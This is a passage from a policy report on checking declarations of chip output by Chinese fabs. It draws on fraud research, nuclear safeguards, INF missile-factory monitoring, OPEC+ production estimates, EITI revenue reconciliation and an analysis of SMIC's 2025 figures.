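| Li and colleagues | No significant effect | Less likely, unless the state is the largest shareholder |
| Shi and colleagues | Less fraud | Allowed for in the model |

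The disagreement may come partly from the data. Wang and colleagues included the lesser sanctions that regional offices impose, and local firms may behave differently in such cases. But similar models applied to the same stock exchanges produced opposite results, so it is not yet clear whether state ownership makes Chinese firms commit more fraud.

Two further studies present state ownership more favourably. Gao and Yang (2019), in *Does Ownership Matter?*, found that private manufacturers were more likely than state-owned ones to act illegally. They reasoned that private firms have less access to state-controlled resources and break rules to get around this. If state-owned offenders are harder to catch, though, a comparison of known offences will make private firms look worse than they are. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *The Governance Role of Minority State Ownership in Non‐state‐owned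 Enterprises*, presented the state as a minority shareholder that can benefit others by deterring fraud in private firms. The Big Fund has this sort of stake in many chip firms.

The finding on detection is better supported, and it affects how much to trust a firm with a clean record. To use invented rates, suppose that one firm in ten misreports, and that regulators catch 40% of private offenders but only 20% of state-owned ones. Out of 1,000 private firms, 60 offenders remain among the 960 with clean records, or 6.3%. Out of 1,000 state-owned firms, 80 remain among 980, or 8.2%. At these rates, a clean record lowers the chance that a state-owned firm is misreporting, but by less than half as much as it does for a private firm.

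### Industries the government wants to succeed

Chipmaking is a priority for China's government, and the evidence on priority industries is more reassuring than the evidence on state ownership. Li and colleagues found that firms in industries supported by the government's five-year plans committed less fraud, and they found no significant difference in how often regulators caught it. *The political effects on corporate financial fraud*, a dissertation, reports that regulators enforce the rules more strictly in such industries.

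The likely explanation limits how far this applies to chips. Li and colleagues suggest that firms with strong government support can raise money easily and so have little need to impress investors with false accounts. A fab that exceeded a production cap would have a different motive for lying, which government support would not remove. Support might even strengthen that motive if the government wanted more chips than the agreement allowed.

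Personal connections can weaken enforcement even when the state owns no shares in a firm. Li and colleagues found that firms headquartered in the birthplace of the securities regulator's current chairperson or vice-chairperson committed more fraud and were less likely to get caught. *Who cooks the books in China, and does it pay?* (2015), a paper on private technology firms, likewise argues that high-level political ties may draw regulators' attention away from dubious conduct. A private firm like Huawei could benefit from such ties as much as a state-owned one.

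State ownership can also make figures harder to check even when nobody has broken a rule. *State Ownership and Financial Statement Comparability* reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in state ownership made Chinese companies' accounts 36.61% less comparable with those of other firms. The effect was stronger where the central government had majority control. An analyst who compared SMIC's costs per wafer with a private rival's might therefore mistake differences in accounting practice for hidden production, or dismiss hidden production as a difference in accounting.

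### Comparing reports with physical measurements

Studies of fraud have to infer what regulators missed. But pollution leaves physical traces, so researchers can sometimes check official figures against independent measurements.

*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compares the sulphur dioxide concentrations that Chinese coal plants reported with satellite measurements of the gas over the same areas. The plants have instruments in their chimneys that record the gas continuously. After stricter limits took effect in July 2014, the reported concentrations fell by roughly 14%. The reports and satellite measurements agreed fairly well where the new limits were moderate, but much less in the regions with the toughest limits, where the satellite data did not clearly show the reported improvement.

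This suggests that some plants falsified or left out readings when the limits became hard to meet. Satellites also pick up sulphur dioxide from other sources nearby, so the evidence can't prove that any one plant did so. It also doesn't test the effect of ownership, because the main comparison is between regions with different limits, and state companies own much of China's coal power in both. Pressure to meet a target explains the difference better than ownership does, and a production cap would put fabs under similar pressure.

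Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied China's switch to automated air-quality monitoring. Before the switch, local officials could influence the readings that the central government received, and those readings affected how their superiors judged them. Cities automated on different dates, and 654 comparisons of readings just before and just after the change showed that reported levels of coarse particles (PM10) rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. Real pollution would not jump on the day a city changed its equipment, so the earlier figures must have been too low. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that the false readings had misled residents as well as the government.

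The stations belonged to the government, so no company's ownership was at issue. The result is still strong evidence that local governments can deceive the central government about something it cares about. It also shows that the central government can largely correct the problem when it wants accurate figures and controls the measuring equipment.

The two studies suggest that automation alone isn't enough. The coal plants' instruments were also automatic, but the plants had access to them. A wafer counter that passed its data through the fab's own software would have a similar weakness. One that reported directly to an inspector would be more like the new air-quality stations.

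### From company accounts to a chip declaration

None of the Chinese fraud studies covers the fabs that matter most for AI. SMIC listed in Shanghai only in 2020, after Wang and colleagues' data end, and CXMT listed in 2026. SMSC and the Shenzhen fabs had no listed shares of their own, so the stock-market rules behind these studies did not apply to them directly. Regulators used to finding invented sales may also be poor at finding chips a fab has hidden to stay under a cap.

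A more basic limit is that all these studies concern governments that officially want the truth. The EPA wanted water utilities to test their water, and China's securities regulator wanted honest accounts, even if it enforced the rules unevenly. The studies therefore provide some evidence about firms and cities that deceive the central government, but almost none about a central government that deceives the other parties to a treaty, because a false figure ordered by the national leadership would never enter the records that researchers study.

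The evidence applies best to fabs that a city owns and local officials check. If Shenzhen's government supervised the figures from its own fabs, the central government should expect to discover fewer errors than at comparable private fabs, and should send its own inspectors. It has less reason to worry about SMSC, where the Big Fund has a larger stake than the two Shanghai funds, although the evidence for central ownership is mixed.

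Even where the evidence applies, ownership has a modest effect. Suppose a private fab had a 10% chance of seriously misreporting its output. If state ownership raised that chance by 29%, the largest difference in the American data, it would become about 13%. In the earlier example, three independent confirmations reduced the chance that a declaration was false from 20% to 1%. The other parties would therefore gain far more from a few measurements that the declarant can't influence than from a change in the fab's ownership.

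## How other agreements have checked state-owned producers

Governments have long had to judge figures from one another's state-owned reactors, missile factories and oil companies. The arrangements they use can cover state-owned producers because they draw on evidence the owner can't easily control, such as an inspector's own measurements or a tanker's movements. How well this works depends mostly on the product, and chips are harder to track than plutonium, missiles or oil.

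### Functional independence at nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert uranium or plutonium to make them. Its agreements with these countries follow a model from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153, which requires each state to keep a national system of accounts for its nuclear material. According to an IAEA article, a national organisation was meant to lay the foundations for international safeguards as far as possible.

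The accounts start inside the plant, which the operator divides into zones, measuring whatever enters or leaves each one. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* describes how these records become accounts for the whole facility and then reports from the state to the agency. The national authority between the plant and the agency does much the same job as BIS does for American chemical declarations. In the United States, this authority is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which says that operators must promptly notify it if their accounts suggest that material is missing, and that they face penalties if they break its rules.

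The phrase "functional independence" comes from paragraph 81 of INFCIRC/153, which lists what the IAEA should consider when deciding how often and how thoroughly to inspect a facility. One factor is how effective the state's accounting system is, including "the extent to which the operators of facilities are functionally independent" of it. In other words, the people who run the plant shouldn't be able to direct the people who account for its material.

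Paragraph 81 doesn't mention ownership. A government that owns a reactor can meet the standard by giving the accounts to a separate authority with its own staff and budget, while a private reactor would do badly if the national authority forwarded the company's reports without checking them. Under the same paragraph, the IAEA also considers how promptly the state reports, how well its reports match the agency's findings, and how much material the country exchanges with others.

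Good accounts can reduce the number of inspections, but only below a ceiling that paragraph 80 sets. For a plant that processes plutonium, the usual maximum in person-days a year is

30 × √E,

where E is the plant's stock or its annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. A plant with 400 kilograms would therefore receive at most 30 × 20 = 600 person-days of routine inspection. Functional independence is one of several reasons why the IAEA might use fewer.

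The reward is limited because functional independence protects mainly against a dishonest operator. In *Objectives, Diversion of Nuclear Material, and the IAEA Safeguards System*, a lecture for officials who run national accounting systems, Buechler (1983) listed states, operators and individuals as potential diverters. A state that wanted to divert plutonium could give orders to both the plant and the accountants, even if they worked in separate offices. For this reason, INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to take its own measurements to verify the state's findings.

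### How inspectors test the accounts

Suppose a state-owned plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 310. It should have 90 kilograms left, and the operator reports 180 drums that hold half a kilogram each. These accounts balance exactly, though real ones never do because every measurement has some error. The example's accounts would still balance if someone had emptied 16 of the drums, refilled them with sand and left the records unchanged.

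Those 16 drums would have held 8 kilograms, roughly the amount the IAEA assumes a country needs for a first bomb. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors have to test about

180 × (1 − 0.1^(1/16)) ≈ 24

drums, chosen at random. The 0.1 is the chance they accept of missing all 16. A cheat could instead remove about 44 grams from every drum, which a quick test might not notice, so inspectors also send a few samples to a laboratory for precise analysis. Between visits, the IAEA's seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the drums.

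None of this depends on who owns the plant. The owner can order the staff to falsify every record, but it doesn't know which 24 drums the inspectors will open. The inspectors still need the accounts, because they then have a specific claim to test and the operator must answer for any difference.

Argentina and Brazil went further in 1991. Their nuclear industries were largely state-owned, and each government had suspected the other of wanting a bomb. They set up a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants, while the IAEA also does its own checks. Each country's plants are therefore inspected partly by people from a former rival, whom their own government can't promote or dismiss. This makes the inspectors more independent than the standard in paragraph 81, and the arrangement would suit an agreement between two governments that distrust each other.

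The IAEA now plans its work for a country as a whole, but it still does not plan by ownership. Cooley and Moran describe six factors it considers, including the country's nuclear capabilities and the technical capabilities of its national accounting system. In its guidance, the IAEA likewise calls the effectiveness of the national system an important factor.

The method's worst failure was in checking whether declarations were complete. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's state-run nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at the same site. Separating Iraq's operators from its accountants more strictly would not have helped, since neither would have reported a programme that the leadership wanted to hide. In March 1995 the agency's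 governing board reiterated that inspections should check that declarations are both correct and complete (IAEA 2013). Later agreements gave inspectors access to more places.

A fab could adopt functional independence quite easily by having its figures collected by people whom neither its managers nor its shareholders can appoint. The material balance would work less well for chips. Wafers, like plutonium, can't multiply inside a plant, so inspectors could compare the blank wafers a fab receives with those it ships, stores and scraps. But a wafer count doesn't show how many good dies the wafers yielded, so inspectors would also have to retest a random sample of the dies the fab recorded as scrap and confirm that it destroyed the rest.

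China and the United States, the two most important parties, also have little experience of being inspected. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, they let the IAEA inspect only the civilian facilities they offer, so neither has ever opened its whole nuclear industry to such inspections.

### The gates of Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allows a rare direct comparison between a state-run factory and a privately run one. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each country watch the gates of one of the other's factories around the clock.

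The Americans went to Votkinsk, where a Soviet state plant had made the banned SS-20 missile. The Soviets went to a Hercules company plant in Magna, Utah. According to a history from the Federation of American Scientists, that plant had made rocket motors for the banned American Pershing II missile until June 1987, a year before the treaty took effect.

Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant. They patrolled the perimeter and could measure, weigh and look inside vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors began monitoring at Magna on 5 July 1988 and worked continuously in 24-hour shifts, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors had no general right to walk through the workshops or read the production records, but they didn't need one because a missile stage is many metres long and had to leave through a gate.

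Votkinsk posed another problem because it still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the SS-25 and the SS-20 looked alike from outside, and missiles left the plant in sealed canisters on railway wagons. The Americans could have up to eight canisters opened each year. For the rest, they relied on CargoScan, an X-ray machine that imaged part of each canister to check that it did not contain an SS-20.

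CargoScan caused the most serious dispute. It was the only part of the inspection system to fall behind schedule, and The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* attributes the delay to the technology and the long negotiations over how to use it. Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents cited the delay as evidence that nobody could verify the treaty. The two governments agreed on equipment and procedures in December 1989, but the dispute resumed in March 1990, when several missiles left Votkinsk without a scan. Soviet officials feared that the machine could reveal more about the SS-25 than they had agreed to show.

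Officials from the Soviet Ministry of Defence Industries then negotiated changes that met these concerns without reducing what the machine could do under the agreement. By the end of March the Americans were scanning the wagons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, monitoring at both plants otherwise developed as the negotiators had planned.

Smaller disagreements started at the factory gates and went to the two governments, then to a joint commission in Geneva if necessary. The Federation of American Scientists describes a strong link between the inspectors' experience and the diplomats' work. For example, the 1989 agreement changed procedures at both factories that had proved impractical in the first year.

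Ownership seems to have made little difference to the checks. Inspectors had broadly the same rights at the two gates. The main exception was CargoScan, an X-ray machine used at Votkinsk because that plant made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. If Hercules had made such a missile, the Soviets would have had the same reason to want an X-ray machine. Because Hercules was privately owned, the American government needed its cooperation to put foreign inspectors at its fence, but the company made rocket motors for the government and had good reason to help.

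Two factories are a small sample, and there is no public evidence that anyone tried to send a banned missile through either gate. The comparison shows that both kinds of owner could accept permanent inspectors, but not that the inspectors would have caught a determined cheat. The treaty did achieve its immediate aim. The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*.

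Gate monitoring under the INF Treaty lasted 13 years, until 2001, and a treaty on long-range missiles kept Americans at Votkinsk until 2009. From at least 2013 until it withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, the United States raised concerns about Russian violations, which Russia denied, according to NTI's *INF Treaty*. The dispute was about a cruise missile from a different manufacturer, so continued monitoring at Votkinsk's gates would not have detected it.

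A fab's products are much easier to get past a gate than missiles are. A 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 130 grams, so the example fab's monthly output of 10,000 wafers weighs 1.3 tonnes and would fit in one lorry. A thousand loose AI dies weigh less than 1.5 kilograms and would fit in a briefcase. An X-ray of a sealed box wouldn't show whether the dies inside work. The INF inspectors also had a simpler task, because one SS-20 would have proved a violation, whereas inspectors checking a production cap would need to count every chip.

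Gate monitoring would be better at checking a fab's capacity. Lithography machines arrive in many large crates, and a fab can't expand much without them. Inspectors who recorded every large machine going in or out could tell whether a declared capacity was still plausible, without learning anything about yields or customers.

### Why OPEC doesn't rely on its members' figures

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and its allies, led by Russia, are known as OPEC+. The group sets production quotas for most of its members to support the price of oil. State companies pump much of the oil, and a government that exceeds its quota earns more as long as the others obey theirs. The quotas are the closest existing parallel to a cap on chip production, and they give governments the same motive to understate output.

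OPEC judges its members by outside estimates of their oil production, which come from analysts and trade publications that it calls secondary sources. *OPEC+ Members to Undergo Annual Oil Capacity Audit Under New Plan* (Lawler, Ghaddar and Astakhova, 2025) traces this practice to old disputes over how much oil members said they were producing. OPEC publishes the average of these estimates and, separately, the figures that governments send it.

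Outsiders can make such estimates because most exported oil travels on ships that anyone can track. For example, a Reuters survey reproduced by Oil & Gas 360 combined shipping data with information from companies that follow oil flows. Traders pay for this information, so the people who collect it have a commercial reason to be right.

The table gives seven members' average crude oil production in 2025, in thousands of barrels a day. The figures come from OPEC's *Monthly Oil Market Report* (2026) for March.

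| Country | Outside estimate | Government's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 9,471 | 9,480 | +0.1% |
| Iraq | 4,011 | 3,775 | −5.9% |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,142 | 3,119 | −0.7% |
| Kuwait | 2,475 | 2,470 | −0.2% |
| Nigeria | 1,510 | 1,453 | −3.8% |
| Libya | 1,296 | 1,372 | +5.9% |
| Venezuela | 937 | 1,081 | +15.4% |

State ownership can't explain these differences. Saudi Arabia and Venezuela both produce mainly through state companies, yet Saudi Arabia's figure matches the outside estimate almost exactly and Venezuela's is 15% higher. Incentives explain them somewhat better. Iraq had a quota and reported less than outsiders estimated, while Libya and Venezuela, which had no quotas, reported more. But seven countries are too few to establish a pattern, and some of the gaps may arise because governments and analysts count different liquids as crude oil.

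Iraq's gap shrank from an average of 325,000 barrels a day in the second quarter of 2025 to 47,000 in the fourth. In late September the central government began to market oil from the Kurdistan region, which had long sold its oil separately. Part of the earlier gap was therefore probably oil that the central government did not control, rather than oil that its own company had hidden.

Adding the countries' figures together hides most of the disagreement. For the ten members that supplied figures for 2025, the two totals differ by only 0.4%, because the overstatements and understatements largely cancel out. A chip agreement that compared only national totals could miss large errors at individual fabs in the same way.

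Even when a reported figure matches an outside estimate, both can leave out some production. Saudi Arabia reported 10.11 million barrels a day for February 2026, and the outside estimate was within a thousand barrels of that. According to a note under OPEC's table, this was the country's supply to the market, and it produced 10.88 million. The other 770,000 barrels a day presumably went into storage. Saudi Arabia disclosed the difference, but outsiders who estimate production from shipments could easily have missed it. They could also miss chips that a fab made and stored.

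OPEC+ also chooses which outside sources it uses for production estimates. It stopped using the International Energy Agency's in 2022 and those of the US government's energy statistics agency in 2025. The sources are independent of any one member, but they all depend on the group to keep using their work. Members could misuse this power if they all wanted to hide the same thing. Such misuse is less likely in a chip agreement between rivals, as long as no country can remove a source alone.

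Private producers can make a quota harder to enforce. Kazakhstan exceeded its target by 144,000 barrels a day in October 2025, more than any other member, according to figures that Lawler and colleagues cite. Foreign companies lead the consortia that run its largest fields, and Kazakh officials have said they can't simply order those companies to cut production. A government that owned the fields outright would find it harder to make that excuse.

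### Outside assessments of oil capacity

In November 2025 OPEC+, which already used outsiders to check its members' output, extended this to their capacity. Quotas start from a baseline that reflects how much each country can produce, so a government that wants to sell more has a reason to exaggerate its capacity. Similarly, in the 1980s several OPEC members announced large increases in their oil reserves while the organisation was discussing whether to base quotas on reserves.

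Under Opec+'s new plan, consultants assess each country's capacity every year, starting with the baselines for 2027. According to Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025), capacity means the average daily output that a country could reach within 90 days and then sustain for a year, taking planned maintenance into account. The one-year requirement matters because an oil field, like a chip fab, can briefly produce more than it can sustain.

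OPEC+ chose DeGolyer and MacNaughton, a Dallas consulting firm, to assess 19 of its 22 members. The other three, Russia, Iran and Venezuela, were under American sanctions and objected to an American firm, which the sanctions might have prevented from working there anyway. OPEC+ planned to use an Indian firm for Russia and Venezuela. The Russian news agency Prime reported in November 2026 that Shri Chandra Energy & Data Processing had worked on the assessment alongside DeGolyer. Iran's capacity was to be its average output from August to October 2026, as estimated by the secondary sources.

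This compromise kept everyone in the plan but made the results harder to compare. In wartime, a country's recent output is also a poor measure of its capacity, and the United States and Iran had been at war since February 2026.

Iraq and Kazakhstan objected to the first results, which they considered too low. Iraq told the group that it could sustain 5.2 million barrels a day, but the consultants put the figure at 5 million, according to *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), or 4.9 million, according to *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026). Iraq warned that it might leave unless it got a higher quota. The threat was credible because Angola had left OPEC over its quota and the United Arab Emirates had left in May.

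On 29 November the members endorsed the assessment as a reference for 2027 but allowed some countries to continue discussions with the consultants until the end of March. Sputnik's *Several OPEC+ States to Hold Extra Consultations to Assess Output Capacity* (2026) quotes the statement. The decision on quotas will wait until 6 June 2027 unless the market allows an earlier one. The consultants gave the group capacity figures that members hadn't written for themselves, but couldn't make a dissatisfied government accept them.

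Capacity should be easier to assess for fabs than for oilfields. An oilfield's wells and rock are underground, so engineers have to infer how much it could produce, and more than five years of production limits had left few recent examples of members pumping freely. A fab's machines stand in one building, and each has a known maximum speed. But the sanctions problem would be at least as bad for fabs. China would have good reason to object to an American firm assessing SMIC, which is under American export controls, and finding qualified engineers from a country acceptable to both sides could take a long time.

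Some outside estimates of capacity are not fully independent of the producers. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), for example, bases its figures for OPEC members partly on what those countries publish.

### Comparing what companies pay with what governments receive

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which began in Britain in 2002, aims to make it harder for officials to steal revenue from oil, gas and mining. More than 50 countries apply its rules. Companies disclose what they paid in taxes, royalties and other charges, and government offices disclose what they received. In the standard procedure, an independent administrator, usually an accounting firm, compares the figures and investigates the larger gaps. A committee of officials, companies and civil society groups oversees the work.

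Suppose a mining company reports paying US$100 million in royalties and the treasury reports receiving US$92 million. The other US$8 million may have been paid late, sent to a different office, or stolen. The comparison is useful because the company wants credit for everything it paid and has no reason to help the treasury hide a shortfall.

That reason disappears if the state owns the company. Officials can tell both sides to report US$92 million, and the administrator will find no gap. The EITI therefore requires more disclosure when a state company is involved. The company has to report both what private partners pay it and what it passes on to the government. The government has to explain how much the company may keep, reinvest or borrow, and disclose any public spending the company does on its behalf, such as fuel subsidies. State companies are expected to publish audited accounts. If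 the state receives oil instead of money, it has to disclose how much it sold and for how much, and the EITI encourages the buyers to report as well.

These rules trace payments until they reach a party with a different owner. In Nigeria, for example, the state oil company owns 49% of Nigeria LNG, a gas exporter, and Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni own the rest. Auditors working under the EITI found that Nigeria LNG had paid the state company billions of dollars in dividends. They also found that the money, which the state company confirmed receiving, had not reached the government's main revenue account. They might have missed this if they had compared only the state company's records with the treasury's, but they also had figures from Nigeria LNG, which the state had not produced alone.

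Matching figures can both be wrong. A company that extracted more ore than it declared and paid royalties only on the declared amount would pass the comparison, because the treasury would have received what the company said it paid. The EITI also has little power over a government that loses interest. It can suspend a country, but Azerbaijan simply left after being suspended in 2017. The United States stopped applying the rules the same year, and China has never adopted them for its own industries.

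The equivalent check for chips is to compare a fab's count of dies with a packaging plant's, much as nuclear accountants compare the amounts sent and received in a plutonium shipment. If one state owns both plants, inspectors would have to follow the supply chain to a supplier or customer that the state doesn't own, and chips the state keeps may never reach an outside customer. Payments also leave records at banks, but when dies move between two buildings of the same company, the only records are the company's own.

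The EITI publishes most of its figures, which lets journalists and campaigners look for gaps that the administrator missed. Fabs treat their yields and customers as trade secrets, so inspectors would have to compare the chip figures in confidence, without that help.

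## Which evidence about Chinese fabs lies outside the state's control

An independent check on a declaration is evidence from a source that the declaring state can neither direct nor punish. Of the ten kinds of evidence that could confirm or contradict China's figures, only satellite images fully meet this definition, and they show little about chips. The Chinese government can't give orders to foreign suppliers, foreign laboratories or international inspectors, but it can make their work difficult or expensive.

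| Source | Who can direct it | Who can punish it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange filings | The firm's board | Chinese and Hong Kong regulators | Company totals for output, sales and stock |
| Company auditors | The firm, as a paying client | Chinese and Hong Kong regulators | Whether revenue and stock match the books |
| State auditors | Central or city government | The same government | Misused state money, false reports from below |
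| Customers | Their owners, sometimes the state | China, or the fab by cutting off supply | What each customer received |
| Foreign suppliers | Their managers and home governments | China, by closing its market | Machines and materials delivered |
| Satellite images | Operators and their home governments | Nobody in China | Sites, buildings and expansion |
| Power use | State-owned grid companies | China | Roughly how busy a site is |
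| Employees | The firm | The firm and the state | Almost everything, including yields |
| Dismantled chips | Foreign laboratories | China, by restricting their business | Who made a chip, and with which process |
| On-site inspectors | The body that sends them | China can refuse entry | Machines, wafer counts and, with access, yields |

In the table, the central government is the declarant. If the worry is that a city government has deceived the central government, more of these sources count as independent, including the central government's auditors.

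### Filings and company auditors

A stock-exchange filing contains the firm's own figures, so it can't independently confirm a declaration that uses the same figures. It is still useful because the firm wrote it for investors and has to keep it consistent with years of earlier accounts. In 中芯国际's *2025 年半年度报告* (2025), the half-year report that SMIC published in Shanghai, the directors guarantee that the contents are true, accurate and complete, and accept legal liability for them. That report was unaudited, and the Hong Kong exchange disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of SMIC's annual results in a notice on their first page.

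Two EY firms, one in Beijing and one in Hong Kong, audit SMIC's annual accounts. Their opinion covers revenue and the value of inventory, and auditors normally attend inventory counts when the inventory is large. But production and utilisation figures appear in management's discussion of the year, which auditors read only for conflicts with the accounts.

Chinese regulators can fine or suspend audit firms. In September 2024 they suspended PwC's Chinese firm for six months and made it pay a total of 441 million yuan for failing to expose a fraud when it audited the property developer Evergrande. Such penalties give other auditors a reason to be careful, but the same powers would make an auditor hesitate to contradict a figure the government wanted to protect.

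SMIC also used to report to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, but it delisted its American shares in June 2019 and ended its duty to report, according to its *2019 Annual Report*. Since 2022, American inspectors have been able to examine audits in China and Hong Kong, but only those of companies that report to the commission.

### Reconciling SMIC's figures for 2025

SMIC could process 948,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, according to Yicai Global's *SMIC* (2025), and 1.059 million a year later, according to TrendForce. These are eight-inch equivalents, in which each 12-inch (300-millimetre) wafer counts as 2.25. SMIC reports that it sold 9.70 million wafers in 2025 and used 93.5% of its capacity. Even if it had added no capacity before December, that utilisation would imply

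948,000 × 12 × 0.935 ≈ 10.64 million wafers,

or 940,000 more than it sold. SMIC did in fact add capacity earlier, since *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits* gives 1.02 million a month for the third quarter. If capacity grew steadily through the year, the utilisation rate implies about 11.26 million wafers.

Unsold stock explains nearly half of the smaller gap. SMIC produced 10.13 million wafers, and the 430,000 it didn't sell went into stock, which grew by 36.8% to 1.60 million. SMIC says it was building up stock in advance. The figures are consistent, since adding 430,000 to the opening stock of 1.17 million gives the closing stock and growth rate that SMIC reports. This rules out a careless error, but invented figures could add up too.

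That leaves a gap of at least 510,000 wafers between the output implied by the utilisation rate and what SMIC produced. The definitions could explain the whole gap. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, SMIC (2026) defines utilisation as "total wafers out divided by estimated total quarterly capacity", and The Standard (2026) gives essentially the same formula for the 2025 rate. "Wafers out" means wafers that finish processing, whether or not anyone buys them. The definition does not specify whether this includes trial wafers and wafers SMIC makes for its own research.

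The capacity in the formula is an estimate and may be lower than the capacity SMIC announces. Dividing the 10.13 million wafers by 93.5% gives about 903,000 a month, 45,000 less than SMIC had at the start of the year. One possible reason is that the announced capacity includes new machines that haven't yet passed the tests needed to make chips for customers, while the estimate doesn't. The two would then differ whenever SMIC is expanding. In August 2026 SMIC said it would accelerate "the qualification of newly added capacity". In 2019 it defined capacity as what its installed machines could process according to their manufacturers, but the definitions at the front of the 2025 report don't include that sentence.

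Wafer complexity is another possible reason. SMIC now counts in "standard logic" wafers, whereas in 2019 it used plain eight-inch equivalents. A wafer that needs more steps than a standard one occupies the machines for longer. If SMIC measures capacity in standard wafers but counts each complicated wafer as one, its fabs could be busy all month and still finish fewer wafers than their stated capacity. SMIC's definition gives a conversion for wafer size but not for complexity.

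A chipmaker can produce more than its stated capacity. Hua Hong Semiconductor, a Chinese contract chipmaker, reported utilisation of 103.8% in its *Reports 2025 Fourth Quarter Results*.

A similar gap appeared in the second and third quarters of 2026, when SMIC's utilisation rates, applied to its capacity at the start of each quarter, implied about 5% more wafers than it shipped. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) gives the third-quarter figures. One would expect a recurring gap if definitions differed or SMIC kept building stock. The gap isn't evidence of deceit, and a firm that wanted to hide wafers would be unlikely to publish a utilisation rate that pointed to them.

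A reader can reasonably conclude that SMIC's fabs were nearly full in 2025 and that output grew by about a fifth, but the published figures don't show how many more wafers the fabs could have made. The unexplained 510,000 equal about 19,000 12-inch wafers a month, almost twice the example fab's output. Before the parties to an agreement could compare declarations, they would have to settle when new machines count as capacity, which wafers count as output and how to convert complicated ones.

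### Advanced output inside an accurate total

Even an accurate total wouldn't show how many advanced wafers SMIC makes. In 2019 the company still broke down wafer sales by process generation, although its chart combined 28 and 14 nanometres. It also told shareholders that 14-nanometre chips had brought in about 1% of wafer revenue in the last quarter of that year.

DIGITIMES reported that SMIC had not given the share of its FinFET processes, which include 14 nanometres and below, since the second quarter of 2020. SMIC then dropped the breakdown by process generation from its results for the first quarter of 2022. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC Removes Mentions of 14nm Node* describes how the company also removed references to the 14-nanometre process from its website. SMIC's 2025 annual report divides wafer revenue only by use and wafer size, and total revenue by region. Its list of seven current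 research projects includes nothing more advanced than 28 nanometres.

SMIC was nevertheless shipping much more advanced chips. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) identified the third generation of its 7-nanometre technology in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. SMIC had good commercial reasons to keep quiet about these chips, whoever owned its shares. The United States had put the company on an export blacklist in 2020 and placed some of its affiliates under stricter rules in 2024.

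The example fab's 10,000 wafers a month would be 2.7% of SMIC's 2025 production. If SMIC switched that many wafers from an older process to one suitable for AI chips, its total wafer production could stay the same. At 32 good dies a wafer, those wafers would yield 3.8 million AI dies a year.

The other published figures set only loose limits on advanced production:

- 12-inch wafers brought in 77.1% of wafer revenue in 2025, or about US$6.8 billion, but many of them carried older chips.
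- SMIC divides wafer revenue among five uses, such as smartphones and consumer electronics, with no separate category for data centres.
- The largest customer accounted for 8.0% of revenue, or about US$750 million. This limits what any one customer could have bought, though a chip designer might order through several companies.

Yields are even harder to infer. SMIC blamed higher depreciation for a fall in its profit margin in late 2025, but TrendForce reported that the Chinese news site Sina put more weight on poor yields in SMIC's 7-nanometre-class production. SMIC's accounts don't separate the two effects.

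### Listed and unlisted fabs

CXMT had to publish much more when it applied to list in Shanghai. Its prospectus of December 2025 gave three and a half years of audited accounts and described three 12-inch fabs in Hefei and Beijing. Utilisation had risen from about 85% in 2022 to about 95% in the first half of 2025. Chinese rules also require companies applying to list to describe their main suppliers and customers, though they can ask to withhold state or commercial secrets. Like SMIC's reports, the prospectus was of limited use for measuring AI chip production, because CXMT mainly sold standard memory for computers, servers and phones, and those sales don't show how many stacks of high-bandwidth memory it could make.

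An unlisted company has to disclose far less. China's public business register shows its shareholders and the capital they have promised, but the company can choose to keep its revenue, profit and number of employees private. It doesn't have to report wafer production or yields there. So the Shenzhen fabs could meet the register's requirements without publishing anything that would help anyone check a declaration.

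A company that builds a fab has to publish an environmental assessment, which may give the planned capacity and the chemicals it will use. Tender notices can name the machines a fab is buying. If the city's investment company sells bonds, its reports to lenders may describe the fabs it owns. But these documents mostly concern plans, and the authorities can keep sensitive parts secret.

The gap between listed and unlisted fabs also exists within SMIC. SMSC has no listed shares of its own, so its results appear only within SMIC's group totals. 凤凰网 reported that outside investors' share of profit at SMIC's partly owned subsidiaries was US$223 million in the third quarter of 2026. That figure includes the share belonging to SMSC's other owners but doesn't list it separately. Outsiders therefore learn little about a fab from a listing unless the fab itself is the listed business.

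### State auditors

State auditors can demand records that an unlisted fab never publishes. China's National Audit Office is part of the central government, while a city's audit office answers both to the city and to the audit office above it. For the Shenzhen fabs, national auditors would therefore be more independent than the city's own.

The central government has shown it will investigate its own chip investments. In 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency opened cases against several senior figures at the Big Fund and its management company, including the fund's president. But Beijing decides which findings to publish. Foreign governments learned of these cases because Beijing announced them, and it could keep an embarrassing audit of a fab secret.

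### Customers and foreign suppliers

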